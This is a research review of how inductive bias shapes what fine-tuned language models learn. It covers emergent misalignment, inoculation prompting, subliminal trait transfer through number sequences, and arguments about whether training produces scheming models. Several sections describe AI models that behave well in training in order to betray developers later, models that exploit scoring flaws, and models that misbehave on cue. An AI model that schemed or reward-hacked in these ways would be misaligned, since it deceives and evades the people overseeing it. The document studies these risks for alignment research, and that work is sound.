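Anna Soligo, Turner and colleagues examined why fine-tuning leads to general misbehaviour when narrow misbehaviour would also fit the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding that the general solution is much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights fits the examples well, and stable if the fit survives small disturbances of the weights. In the linear example, the solution that spreads has a squared norm of 3² + 1² = 10, compared with 100 for the purely medical solution, u = 0 and v = 10.

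These measures improve on saying that the model learned whatever its inductive bias favoured, because an experimenter can calculate them, and use them to choose between the two candidates, without knowing which solution ordinary training finds. But they compare end points reached from one set of starting weights, so they can't show whether the architecture or the earlier data makes the general solution easier. Either could have produced the multipliers in the linear example. A narrow solution is also hard to obtain, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce one. An experimenter can penalise changes to the model's answers on other topics, but this gives the narrow model information about those topics that the general model never had.

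Zhang, Weckauff and their co-authors varied part of the optimiser instead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several step-size schedules, some of which raise the step size again at intervals and so might push training towards a different solution. No schedule gave a clearly better-aligned model at an equal or lower training loss, and in most of their experiments misalignment increased as the training loss fell. The starting weights were more informative, since the model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation across questions in its alignment scores afterwards. The schedule is only one part of the optimiser, though, so these runs do not show what a different update rule would do.

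### A short rule or a learned character

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that training favours shorter rules, and "give harmful answers" is shorter than "give harmful answers when the request is for code". A rival explanation uses the persona selection model, which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes. On this view, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many kinds of character, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. Insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on it shifts the model towards such characters, along with their other habits.

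We can express the character account using the Bayesian equation. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, the helpful assistant is 1,000 times as probable as a malicious character, and that the malicious character is twice as likely to write each insecure reply. After ten examples, the malicious character is slightly more probable, because 2^10 = 1,024. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would be equally likely to write it, and the odds would stay at 1,000 to 1. This calculation can't be literally right, because after thousands of examples the assistant's probability would be almost zero, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4o still gave normal answers to most questions. But it does show how the meaning of an example could affect what a model learns from it.

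The two accounts make different predictions when the replies stay the same but their justification changes. If we measure the length of a rule without reference to pretraining, the justification should matter only if it makes one of the rules longer or shorter. On the character account, a good reason for writing flawed code should limit the spread of misbehaviour, because a decent person with that reason would write the same code. The character account also predicts that changing what a model has learned about people who write flawed code should change how far the misbehaviour spreads. The disagreement largely disappears if we measure length by how easy a rule is to express given the pretrained weights, because a familiar character may then be the shortest description of the data.

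### Changing the prompt used in training

In their first experiments, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which users justified their requests for insecure code by saying they needed it for educational purposes. These models did not give misaligned answers to the standard questions.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general method. In their simplest test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both in unrelated conversations. When they repeated the training, they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every example and left the answers unchanged. The data now fitted a model that always speaks Spanish and a model that speaks it only when told to equally well. When tested without the instruction, the model answered unrelated requests in English, though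 still often in capitals. Training with an instruction about capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish.

The same method works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets: insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The last dataset is harmless, but training on it also makes models misaligned. The instruction sharply lowered misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

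Tan and colleagues tested whether the content of the added text matters. They used a placebo, an instruction worded much like an effective one but without any mention of flawed code. It did not reduce misalignment, and neither did an arbitrary string of symbols. A learner with a bias towards short rules could have used any added text equally well as a signal for when to misbehave, so these results favour an explanation in which the content matters.

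Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found a way to predict from the starting weights, before fine-tuning, which instructions will work. They measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour in the original model, and compared this with how well the instruction protected the model when added to the training examples. In four experiments the correlations were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90. The method is still sensitive to small changes in wording. When the unwanted behaviour was agreeing with a user's wrong answer, one instruction told the model to behave as though the user had solved the problem correctly. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made this instruction much less effective.

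Inoculation changes the fine-tuning data and keeps the model and the optimiser fixed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of earlier learning. But an English sentence in that data can change how the model generalises only if the model has already learned English. The effect of inoculation therefore depends on both the new data and the old.

Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment often remains after inoculation but appears only in certain contexts. Statements that resemble the training instruction can trigger it, even when they mean the opposite. This is hard to explain on the character account, which predicts that a prompt telling the model to be good should bring out a good character. The finding suggests that the model also learned to respond to the form of the instruction.

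They found a similar result when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code (20 per cent) and ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but to 22.3 per cent when told to write its answers inside a piece of Python code. In another experiment, they trained a model on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. This model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a message about boredom on a fishing trip, and never to the same message about a road trip.

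Because these mixtures include harmless examples, a model that misbehaved on every topic would not fit the data, but one that misbehaved only on code, or only on fish recipes, still would. The models learned something in between. They give harmful answers on many subjects, but mainly when something in the prompt resembles the bad examples. Both accounts can accommodate this after the fact, either as a rule with a condition or as a character that appears under certain conditions, but neither predicts how broad the condition will be.

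### Changing what the model learned earlier

To isolate the influence of earlier data, an experimenter has to change that data while keeping the fine-tuning examples and method the same. Tan and colleagues did this on a small scale with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first taught the model to answer in capitals after the prompt "You are Alice" and in Spanish after the prompt "You are Bob". They then tried inoculation with prompts that depend on these associations, which worked only on a model that had been through the first stage. The architecture was the same with and without that stage, so the difference came from what the model had learned about the two names.

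Attempts to do the same for emergent misalignment have produced conflicting results. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that became misaligned after learning reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), they eliminated the misalignment by training on additional documents, written like pretraining text, that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. But *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents does not protect against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. The character account predicts the first result, but that result is weak support for it until someone explains why the two findings differ.

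*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) made a larger change to the earlier data, comparing four models whose pretraining text differed in its discussion of AI. For instance, the researchers filtered the text or added more about well-behaved systems. Some of these models behaved much better than others before fine-tuning, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. A defender of the character account could answer that all four corpora still contained plenty of human villains. That may be true, but unless the account specifies beforehand which texts matter, no result of this kind could count against it.

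A behaviour learned in fine-tuning can spread broadly even when it is harmless and the training data contains nothing like a human character. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on an artificial language in which every task has two valid answers, such as the first or the last item of a sequence. They trained the model to give one kind of answer in all tasks, then fine-tuned it to give the other kind in a single task on a single topic. It began to give the second kind in other tasks and on other topics as well. When they varied the pretraining data, more examples of the second kind led to a broader spread for a task that was hard for the model. This is good evidence that earlier data can be a separate cause of how far a behaviour spreads, though the model was much smaller and simpler than those that people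 use.

What a model has already learned about the facts also seems to affect how it generalises. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes fine-tuning on pairs of datasets that are identical except for one reversed fact. A model became misaligned when it had strong prior evidence against the version it was trained on, although neither version was harmful. After training on mildly wrong solutions to mathematics problems, 4 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60 per cent after training on the most obviously wrong solutions. A preference for short rules does not explain this difference, because the rule "give wrong answers" is equally short in both cases. However, the datasets also differed, so a sharper test would use a single dataset and vary what the model had learned about the facts beforehand, as in the experiment with Alice and Bob.

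### Where the misbehaviour spreads

If fine-tuning taught a model a universal rule, or replaced its character altogether, we would expect misbehaviour on any question that leaves room for it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, show that it is concentrated near the training data. They took 822 requests that allow a harmful answer and recorded the activations that each request produced in the original model, that is, the numbers that pass between its layers. They then measured how far these were from the average activations for the fine-tuning prompts. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, closer requests received more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. (They calculated it on averages of up to 20 requests and at the layer that gave the best result, so the link for a single request is probably weaker.)

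For comparison, Li and colleagues instructed the original models to be evil. The average correlation with distance was −0.08, and they conclude that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of an evil persona. But this average includes −0.66 for one model and +0.69 for another, so distance did matter in some models, though in opposite directions. Their evidence about format is stronger. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5 per cent on average. Askin and colleagues found a related pattern when they fine-tuned models on 12 combinations of topic and task. Misbehaviour spread easily across topics, such as from medicine to finance or sports, but less easily across tasks, such as from giving advice to writing summaries.

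These results count against strong versions of both accounts but leave room for a weaker one, in which learned characters play some part. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence for this. It identified patterns of internal activity linked to deception, sarcasm and manipulation that became stronger in misaligned models. Artificially strengthening single patterns made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The paper traced the patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. The character account therefore identifies something in the model that can produce the behaviour, but it cannot predict from a dataset's content whether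 fine-tuning will bring it out.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, the fine-tuning data have no visible connection to the behaviour they produce. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025. As *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains, they gave a teacher model some trait, such as a preference for cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on these continuations, and the student often acquired the same trait. A very large set of functions fits such data, because a model can reproduce number sequences equally well whatever animal it names as its favourite.

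Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting weights that teacher and student share. In the linear regression example, the prediction for the input (1, 2) can stand for a number sequence, and w2 for the preference for cats. Both models start at (0, 0). Giving the teacher this preference moves it to (0, 1), so its prediction for the number sequence is 2. A student trained to predict 2 for this input moves along (1, 2) and ends at (0.4, 0.8). It has acquired most of the teacher's preference from an input that isn't about cats. A student that starts at (3, 0) initially predicts 3, and the same training moves it to (2.8, −0.4), which is a slight aversion to cats. Both students have the same data and optimiser, so the different results come from their starting weights.

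In a linear model, if the teacher's weights change by Δ, a student with the same starting weights trained on input x moves by (x·Δ)x/|x|². The inner product of this movement with Δ is (x·Δ)²/|x|², which is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher.

Language models that start fine-tuning from the same weights share both the random weights from which pretraining began and everything that pretraining added. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated these using families of small models that differ in one respect at a time. Each student learned from number sequences produced by a teacher that preferred a particular animal. They compared the student's preference for that animal with those of control students, which had learned from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students exceeded every control,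 and by how much the typical student among them exceeded its matched control.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among these |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: random start, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: data order, but not random start | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: the same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
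| OLMo: random start, but not pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo: pretraining text, but not random start | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia and OLMo: different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some transfer occurred in every row, so a shared start is not necessary, contrary to what *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) and others had argued. It clearly strengthens the effect in Pythia. In OLMo, models with the same random start and different pretraining text did no better than models that shared neither. The benefit of a common random start therefore depends on the model family, or on how the pretraining data differ, since the Pythia models all learned from the same text in different orders. (Tang and colleagues also discovered that several published models, supposedly with different random starts, had the same one. They had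 to train new models to make the comparison.)

The method of fine-tuning also has a large effect. Many researchers use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's flexibility depends on a number called its rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that a preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. The paper's title goes too far, because Tang and colleagues did find transfer with all weights trained, though in a much smaller model. The effect also depends on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the test used the same system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) as the fine-tuning, but in 12.9 per cent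 without a system prompt, which is not far above the original model's 8.9 per cent.

Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues recorded these frequencies, then built sequences by drawing numbers independently at the same rates. These artificial sequences passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Any kind of learner could pick up the frequencies, but they can convey a preference for an animal only through connections between numbers and animals that the student's weights already contain. Models with different architectures evidently share some of these connections.

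In the final experiment, Tang and colleagues saved copies of a Pythia model at 13 points in its pretraining, used each as teacher and as student, and measured the transfer for every pair in this grid. All the copies in a grid had the same architecture and random start, so the differences between them came from pretraining. Some copies were better teachers than students, and others the reverse. Across 13 such grids, the transfer was close to one number for the teacher multiplied by one number for the student, with a correction for how near the two copies were in training. This formula accounted for 90 to 97 per cent of the variation in pairs that they had not used to fit it. In percentage points, the effect of a better teacher depends strongly on the student, and is small when the student is poor. On a logarithmic scale, the product becomes a sum and the effects of teacher and student are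 nearly independent.

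## Arguments in AI alignment that rest on inductive bias

Researchers test how far a fine-tuned model generalises from its training by asking it questions on other topics. This would work poorly on a scheming model, which behaves well in training to gain power later and would probably behave well in any test it recognised. Some writers on AI alignment have therefore tried to judge how likely scheming is from general facts about training, relying heavily on inductive bias.

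Carlsmith compares four kinds of model that could all earn a high reward, the score that training tries to raise. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, a limited period of activity that training scores as a unit. A "training saint" has the goal of collecting gold coins in the episode. A second kind of model has a different goal, one that almost always goes along with gold coins in training. A third has the reward itself as its goal. A schemer has a goal that lies beyond the episode, and collects coins because a high reward helps it get through training with that goal intact. These four kinds form the stated set of candidates that an explanation by inductive bias requires. If all four earn the same reward, the reward can't explain why training produces one rather than another.

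### Simplicity that earns reward and simplicity as an extra

Carlsmith describes two ways a property such as simplicity could affect whether SGD produces a schemer or a training saint. First, it might help a model earn reward. For example, a schemer whose goal takes fewer weights to store has more weights left over for collecting coins. Second, SGD might favour simplicity in addition to reward, and so produce the schemer even if the training saint collected just as many coins. Only the second treats inductive bias as a separate cause, because in the first we could predict the outcome, apart from noise, from which model earns the most reward.

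An experiment could in principle test whether SGD favours simple goals only because they free weights that the network can use to increase reward. If a network has far more weights than its task can use, freeing a few of them does not increase reward. A preference for simple goals that persisted in such a network would be evidence that SGD favours simplicity independently of its effect on reward.

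Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose arguments Carlsmith discusses at length, suggested to him that the two descriptions are versions of the same question. We can hold the biases fixed and ask which model earns the most reward, or hold the loss fixed and ask which model the biases favour most. Carlsmith doubts that this makes the distinction irrelevant. If we know that a buyer is looking hard for the cheapest house and has other preferences that we understand poorly, Carlsmith would predict the purchase from the price. In the Bayesian equation for log odds, the likelihood and prior terms add, as Hubinger's view suggests. But the arguments for scheming concern models that earn equal reward, like houses with the same price, so the likelihood term is zero and the prediction depends entirely on the poorly understood biases.

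### The counting argument

The strict counting argument has two premises. The first is that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward: gold coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself. The second is that a schemer can have almost any goal beyond the episode, as long as behaving well in training is a good way to pursue it. The argument concludes that there are more possible schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

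A similar argument would prove that nobody can build a car, since almost no arrangement of car parts is a car. The counting argument is somewhat better, because it counts only models that already get high reward. But it still works only if SGD chooses among those models roughly at random. Carlsmith doesn't see why SGD would, so he doesn't rely on the strict version of the argument. His analogy is Bob, who is choosing a restaurant in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If every restaurant is equally likely, the probability that Bob chooses a Chinese one is 91 per cent. If the two cuisines are equally likely, it is 50 per cent. Without knowing Bob's taste, it is hard to say which assumption is better.

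Even an enormous majority of schemers might matter little. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of remaining goals. Carlsmith points out that about 100 steps would then overcome the majority, and a large training run may have more than a million. However, those steps would remove the schemers only if something favoured the other goals. Carlsmith thinks something may, because scheming has disadvantages, such as the extra reasoning about when to betray the developers. If schemers earned exactly as much reward as the others, and no bias favoured either, further training would not change the odds.

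Carlsmith is persuaded by a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to be a schemer and still earn high reward, so unless we have a good reason to think that training won't produce one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters, since he wouldn't give similar weight to the idea that a model behaves well to get its developers a pay rise. But he admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled, and that he may take scheming seriously partly because people around him do. The argument is about what to believe when we know little about the biases of SGD, so it can't be evidence about what those biases are.

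### The same argument applied to overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) apply the same reasoning to ordinary learning. A network that does well on new inputs has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that merely fits its training data can do almost anything on other inputs. More networks therefore overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning we should expect SGD to produce one that overfits.

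Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training problems has more than 430 million digits. A function drawn uniformly from these would solve only about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million unseen problems, but networks trained on this task generalise. The example refutes any counting argument that gives every function the same probability, as the uniform choice in the seven-bit table does.

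Belrose and Pope trace the fault to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability when we know of no reason to favour one. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Scheming gets a probability of one half if the outcomes are "scheming" and "not scheming", but nearly all the probability if they are individual goals.

They think the objection also defeats the hazy version, since one could equally have said that there are lots of ways to overfit. Carlsmith replied that this would have been a reasonable thing to say before anyone had looked. If we learn that Bob went golfing last week in a city with ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, that tells us something about his leisure but little about what he eats. Similarly, to use good generalisation as evidence against scheming, one would have to name a property that SGD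 prefers and show that networks that generalise have it and schemers lack it.

The absence of overfitting doesn't by itself show that a model isn't a schemer, because a schemer would also have low test error on inputs like the training data. Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that training performance predicts test performance very well, even when the test set looks fairly different. This evidence is more relevant, but a schemer would behave differently only where it expected to succeed, and ordinary test sets don't contain such situations.

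### Counting weights instead of functions

Hubinger replied that the parody fails because it counts functions rather than the programs that compute them. Suppose all the training points lie on a straight line. The line is only one function, while countless others memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. But many different programs compute the line, because a short program leaves room for extra code that doesn't affect the output.

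Another participant in the debate gave the example of a network whose weights hold one megabyte, or 8 million bits. If memorising the training data takes up half of these bits, there are 2^4,000,000 ways to fill the rest. If a simple algorithm takes up one kilobyte, there are 2^7,992,000. By this count, the simple solutions vastly outnumber the memorised ones, so we should expect networks to generalise. Buzaglo and colleagues make the same idea precise in their proof about small networks inside large ones, but Pakman and colleagues note that experiments on how much of the weight space good networks occupy have had conflicting results.

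The comparison with overfitting therefore doesn't refute an argument about weight settings, but that argument needs a different premise. The settings that produce a schemer, whatever its goal, must outnumber those that produce the other kinds of model, and it isn't enough that schemers can have more goals.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model stores its goal in a part of its weights where one setting in 2^17 means "collect gold coins" and nearly all the others mean something that would motivate scheming. Suppose also that a schemer needs k bits of extra machinery to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and when to stop behaving well. Each bit that has to take a fixed value halves the number of settings, so the ratio of schemers to training saints is about 2^(17 − k) to 1. Which group is larger therefore depends on k. With k = 10, schemers outnumber training saints by about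 128 to 1, and with k = 25, training saints outnumber schemers by about 256 to 1.

Carlsmith mentions that a schemer's extra reasoning might take up additional weights. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, a reader argued that a powerful AI would be able to plan and deceive anyway, which would make k small. Neither offers a measurement. Hubinger said he would gladly count over the weights of real networks, but that nobody understands the space well enough to do so. One of the two essayists replied that a calculation from the actual distribution of initial weights would no longer rely on indifference, and so wouldn't be a counting argument. By then they disagreed more about whether to call the calculation a counting argument than about whether anyone could do it.

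### Random choice without a stated procedure

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the need for a measure with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then choose a chord (a straight line from one point on the circle to another) at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose it. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. All three methods choose uniformly, but from different sets. In the same way, "most goals" has no definite meaning until someone explains how to draw a goal. Carlsmith accepts in a footnote that his counts need a measure.

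*Counting arguments in AI safety* answers a reader's objection that some proportions hardly depend on the measure. The reader argued that goals compatible with human survival will make up a tiny share unless we build detailed information about human welfare into the measure. The paper replies that only a tiny share of the possible genomes for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it isn't very hard to set up a selection process that regularly leads to legs. A small share is therefore compatible with a high probability if the selection is strong and of the right kind. The paper still treats counts as some evidence, but gives them less weight the further they are from how developers actually train models.

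The comparison with chords is limited because Bertrand's question has no answer only for lack of a rule for drawing the chord. Developers do specify how they draw a network's initial weights, which data they use and how they update the weights. Their procedure therefore has a definite probability of producing a schemer, even if nobody can calculate it.

### The simplicity argument

Simplicity arguments are meant to supply the missing measure. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so SGD can give it one of the simplest. The other kinds of model have to aim at gold coins, reward or something close to them. If SGD favours simple models, schemers have an advantage. In Hubinger's version, all the models have equally complex knowledge of the world and equally complex planning, so they differ only in their goals.

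Carlsmith separates three meanings of simplicity. The first is the length of the program we would get by rewriting the model's algorithm in a language such as Python. The second is the number of weights the network uses for the algorithm. In the third, which he calls trivial simplicity, a hypothesis is simpler just because it has a higher prior probability, as "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". If "simple" has this third meaning, the claim that SGD favours simple models is true by definition and explains nothing. Belrose and Pope similarly object that in a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, "short" just means "likely".

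Carlsmith estimates how many weights a schemer could save compared with a model that aims at honesty. If a model with a trillion weights uses 1 per cent of them for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the model. The real saving would be much smaller, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to seem honest in training. The two models differ only in how many weights they need to turn a concept they already have into a goal. If a model has 2^50 concepts, it can label each of them with 50 bits. At one weight per bit, pointing to an average concept takes about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

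Carlsmith infers that the advantage is probably very small. This is reasonable on one of his two descriptions of selection, in which simplicity matters only because it earns reward, since 50 spare weights in a trillion can hardly raise the reward. It doesn't follow on the other, in which SGD favours simplicity regardless of reward. If each extra bit halved the probability of a goal, as it roughly did for the seven-bit functions of Mingard and colleagues, 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. Whether anything like this halving applies to the goals of a language model is an open question, and Carlsmith declines to assume that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity.

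A strong preference for simple goals would also lead to odd predictions. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only on gold coins should end up with that goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and notes that in the usual stories about schemers, their goals have some connection to their training. One could reply that training makes the concepts it uses easier to adopt as goals, but that would apply to gold coins and reward as well.

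Belrose and Pope offer a parody of this argument too. A network that overfits could do something very simple outside its training data, such as always giving the same answer, so a preference for simplicity should lead to overfitting. This parody is weaker than their first one. As Carlsmith replied, a function that fits the training data and then switches to a constant answer isn't obviously simple, because it has to include the switch.

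### Two goals and three ways of listing them

Carlsmith discusses, but doesn't put much trust in, a picture where a model stores its concepts in a numbered list and its goal is the number of an entry. We can use it to compare a model that wants gold coins in the episode with one that wants as much hydrogen as possible over all time and collects coins as a means to that end. Suppose that a goal's complexity is the number of binary digits in its entry number, and that each extra digit halves the probability that training produces the goal. Entry 15 takes 4 digits and entry 125,355 takes 17.

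| How the list is arranged | Gold coins | Hydrogen | Odds of hydrogen to gold coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest definition in terms of physics first | Entry 125,355: 17 digits | Entry 15: 4 digits | 8,192 to 1 |
| Concept used most often in training first | Entry 15: 4 digits | Entry 125,355: 17 digits | 1 to 8,192 |
| Any order, with every number written in 50 digits | 50 digits | 50 digits | 1 to 1 |

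The two candidates, their rewards and the rule of counting digits are the same in every row. Rearranging the list is enough to reverse the ranking, as we would expect from Muhlstein's theorem about description languages. Adding ten digits for a schemer's extra reasoning makes the odds 8 to 1 for hydrogen in the first row, about 8.4 million to 1 against it in the second, and 1,024 to 1 against it in the third.

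Anyone who predicts scheming from simplicity therefore has to defend a particular way of describing goals. A network contains no such list, but researchers could adapt the method Marty and colleagues used to measure the length of a rule. Before training the model on data that fits both goals, they would fine-tune separate copies to pursue each goal openly and count the examples each copy needs. They could also add text about hydrogen to the model's earlier training. If frequent use makes a concept easier to adopt as a goal, more runs should then end with the hydrogen goal.

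### Whether known biases count against scheming

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, partly because the known biases of neural networks work against it. Networks are biased towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little under small changes in input, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. Belrose and Pope also describe deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, in which it would be hard to implement the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind more interesting than the dispute about indifference. Good evidence that SGD disfavours schemers would make it largely irrelevant what we should believe without evidence.

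The claim about frequency does better than the counting argument on two of the tests for a named bias. Researchers can define frequency without reference to whether a model schemes, and they can change a network's frequency bias, as Teney and colleagues did by replacing ReLU with other activation functions. The claim's connection with the candidates is weak, because whether an input has changed "a little" depends on how we represent it. "Is 7 prime?" and "Is 9 prime?" differ by one character, yet a useful language model has to answer them differently. Its layers presumably turn the two questions into very different internal states, and they could do the same with signs that someone is or isn't watching. A schemer also arguably doesn't change at all, since, as Carlsmith replied, it pursues the same goal in training and afterwards.

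Dubiński and colleagues showed that a language model can be fine-tuned to misbehave on cue, but their training data included examples of bad behaviour. A schemer's training would not reward its later betrayal, so a bias towards smooth functions could have more influence in that case. To test this, one could give the same training to models with stronger and weaker biases towards smoothness, and compare how often they acquire a conditional behaviour that the data allow but don't require.

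The claim about depth is harder to apply to current models than to those of 2024. Many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they don't have to complete a plan in a single pass through their layers.

Belrose and Pope also compare neural networks with the brain, whose language areas don't pretend to model language while pursuing a hidden objective. Critics answered that whole people often misrepresent themselves when somebody is choosing among them, as job applicants and politicians do. Hubinger also considers scheming unlikely in a model that has only learned to predict text, so the comparison with language areas supports a conclusion he already accepts. He is mainly worried about the training that comes afterwards.

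### Whether scheming is the wrong level of description

Claims about inductive bias usually concern functions or weights, whereas scheming involves motives. In a 2025 online discussion about how to control what language models learn beyond their training data, a reader asked whether "inductive bias" could apply to something like scheming or was only a metaphor. The researcher who started the discussion agreed that the term is normally used at a much lower level, and so prefers "generalisation propensities". To measure one, the researcher trains a model on a narrow signal and then tests it for a broad trait, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. In the researcher's view, a theory of such traits should be consistent with what is true of simpler systems, but must go further to answer questions about safety.

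The term "inductive bias" applies here because Mitchell's definition covers whatever makes training produce a schemer instead of a training saint from the same data. The reader's doubt is better understood as a doubt about evidence. Smoothness and description length are properties of functions, so drawing conclusions about motives from them requires knowing which functions a schemer and a training saint would compute. Studying traits directly avoids this step, but the results may hold only for the models tested. Rates of emergent misalignment, for example, varied greatly between models.

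Belrose and Pope question the level of description more radically. They think that ascribing a goal to an AI only summarises its behaviour, and that training produces many habits tied to particular situations. They see no reason to expect a separate component that stores a goal, and point out that networks trained as a whole for one task generally do better than networks assembled from reusable parts. If they are right, the numbered list of concepts corresponds to nothing in a real model. Carlsmith answered that explicit goals explain some human behaviour. For example, he might buy a flight to New York because he wants to go there.

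Belrose and Pope hold that two agents can't differ in their goals without behaving differently in some possible situation. A schemer and a training saint behave differently when betrayal would succeed, so they remain distinct candidates even if goals are only summaries of behaviour. But their view undermines the assumption that an agent has a single slot for its goal, which every goal is equally available to fill. Both the counting argument and the list of concepts rely on that assumption.

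### Selection and prior in the behavioural selection model

The behavioural selection model separates what training rewards from other factors that make some motives more likely than others. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by the model's author, explains it with a causal graph. The graph begins with a cognitive pattern, roughly a process inside the AI that affects its choices, and traces the possible consequences of those choices. One is that the pattern still influences the AI's behaviour when people use the system after training. The model predicts that the patterns most likely to have this influence are those whose actions in training do most to bring it about.

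Three kinds of pattern stand out. Fitness-seekers want this influence for its own sake, or want something that leads directly to it, such as reward. Schemers want it as a means to almost any long-term goal. Kludges are collections of aims that happen to suit the training tasks, such as flattering the user or writing a software test's expected answers directly into the code. At their most successful, all three lead to the same behaviour in training, so selecting on behaviour can't favour one over another. The author attributes the choice to implicit priors, meaning other properties that make some motives more likely to arise.

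This has the same structure as the Bayesian equation, with selection in place of the likelihood. Suppose a kludge is initially 20 times as probable as a schemer (an invented figure), and both behave equally well in training. The odds then stay at 20 to 1 however long training lasts. Now suppose developers add new kinds of task, each of which halves the odds on the kludge because the kludge's habits suit the task less well than deliberate planning does. After five additions the odds are 20 to 32, so the schemer is more probable. A more varied training set could therefore make scheming more likely without any change in the prior.

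The differences between these motives matter after training. Many current models exploit flaws in how developers score their work. If a model does this because it wants reward, a more capable version might look for new ways to get it, including ways that harm people, whereas a model acting from a collection of habits is unlikely to pursue a strategy unlike anything in its training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that people who observe the cheating often don't distinguish between these explanations.

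The behavioural selection model includes a list of candidate motives and an explanation of why training might not separate them, but no measurement of the implicit priors. Fitness-seekers and schemers are simple in the sense that each has a single goal for every situation, but nobody has shown that SGD favours this kind of simplicity. If we inferred the priors from whichever motive an AI turned out to have, they would again be inductive bias by exclusion. According to the follow-up, the model also leaves out an AI's own reflection on its motives, though that reflection might be their main cause. An AI's motives may also change while people are using it, particularly if its copies can exchange information and keep memories.

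### What a direct test would have to change

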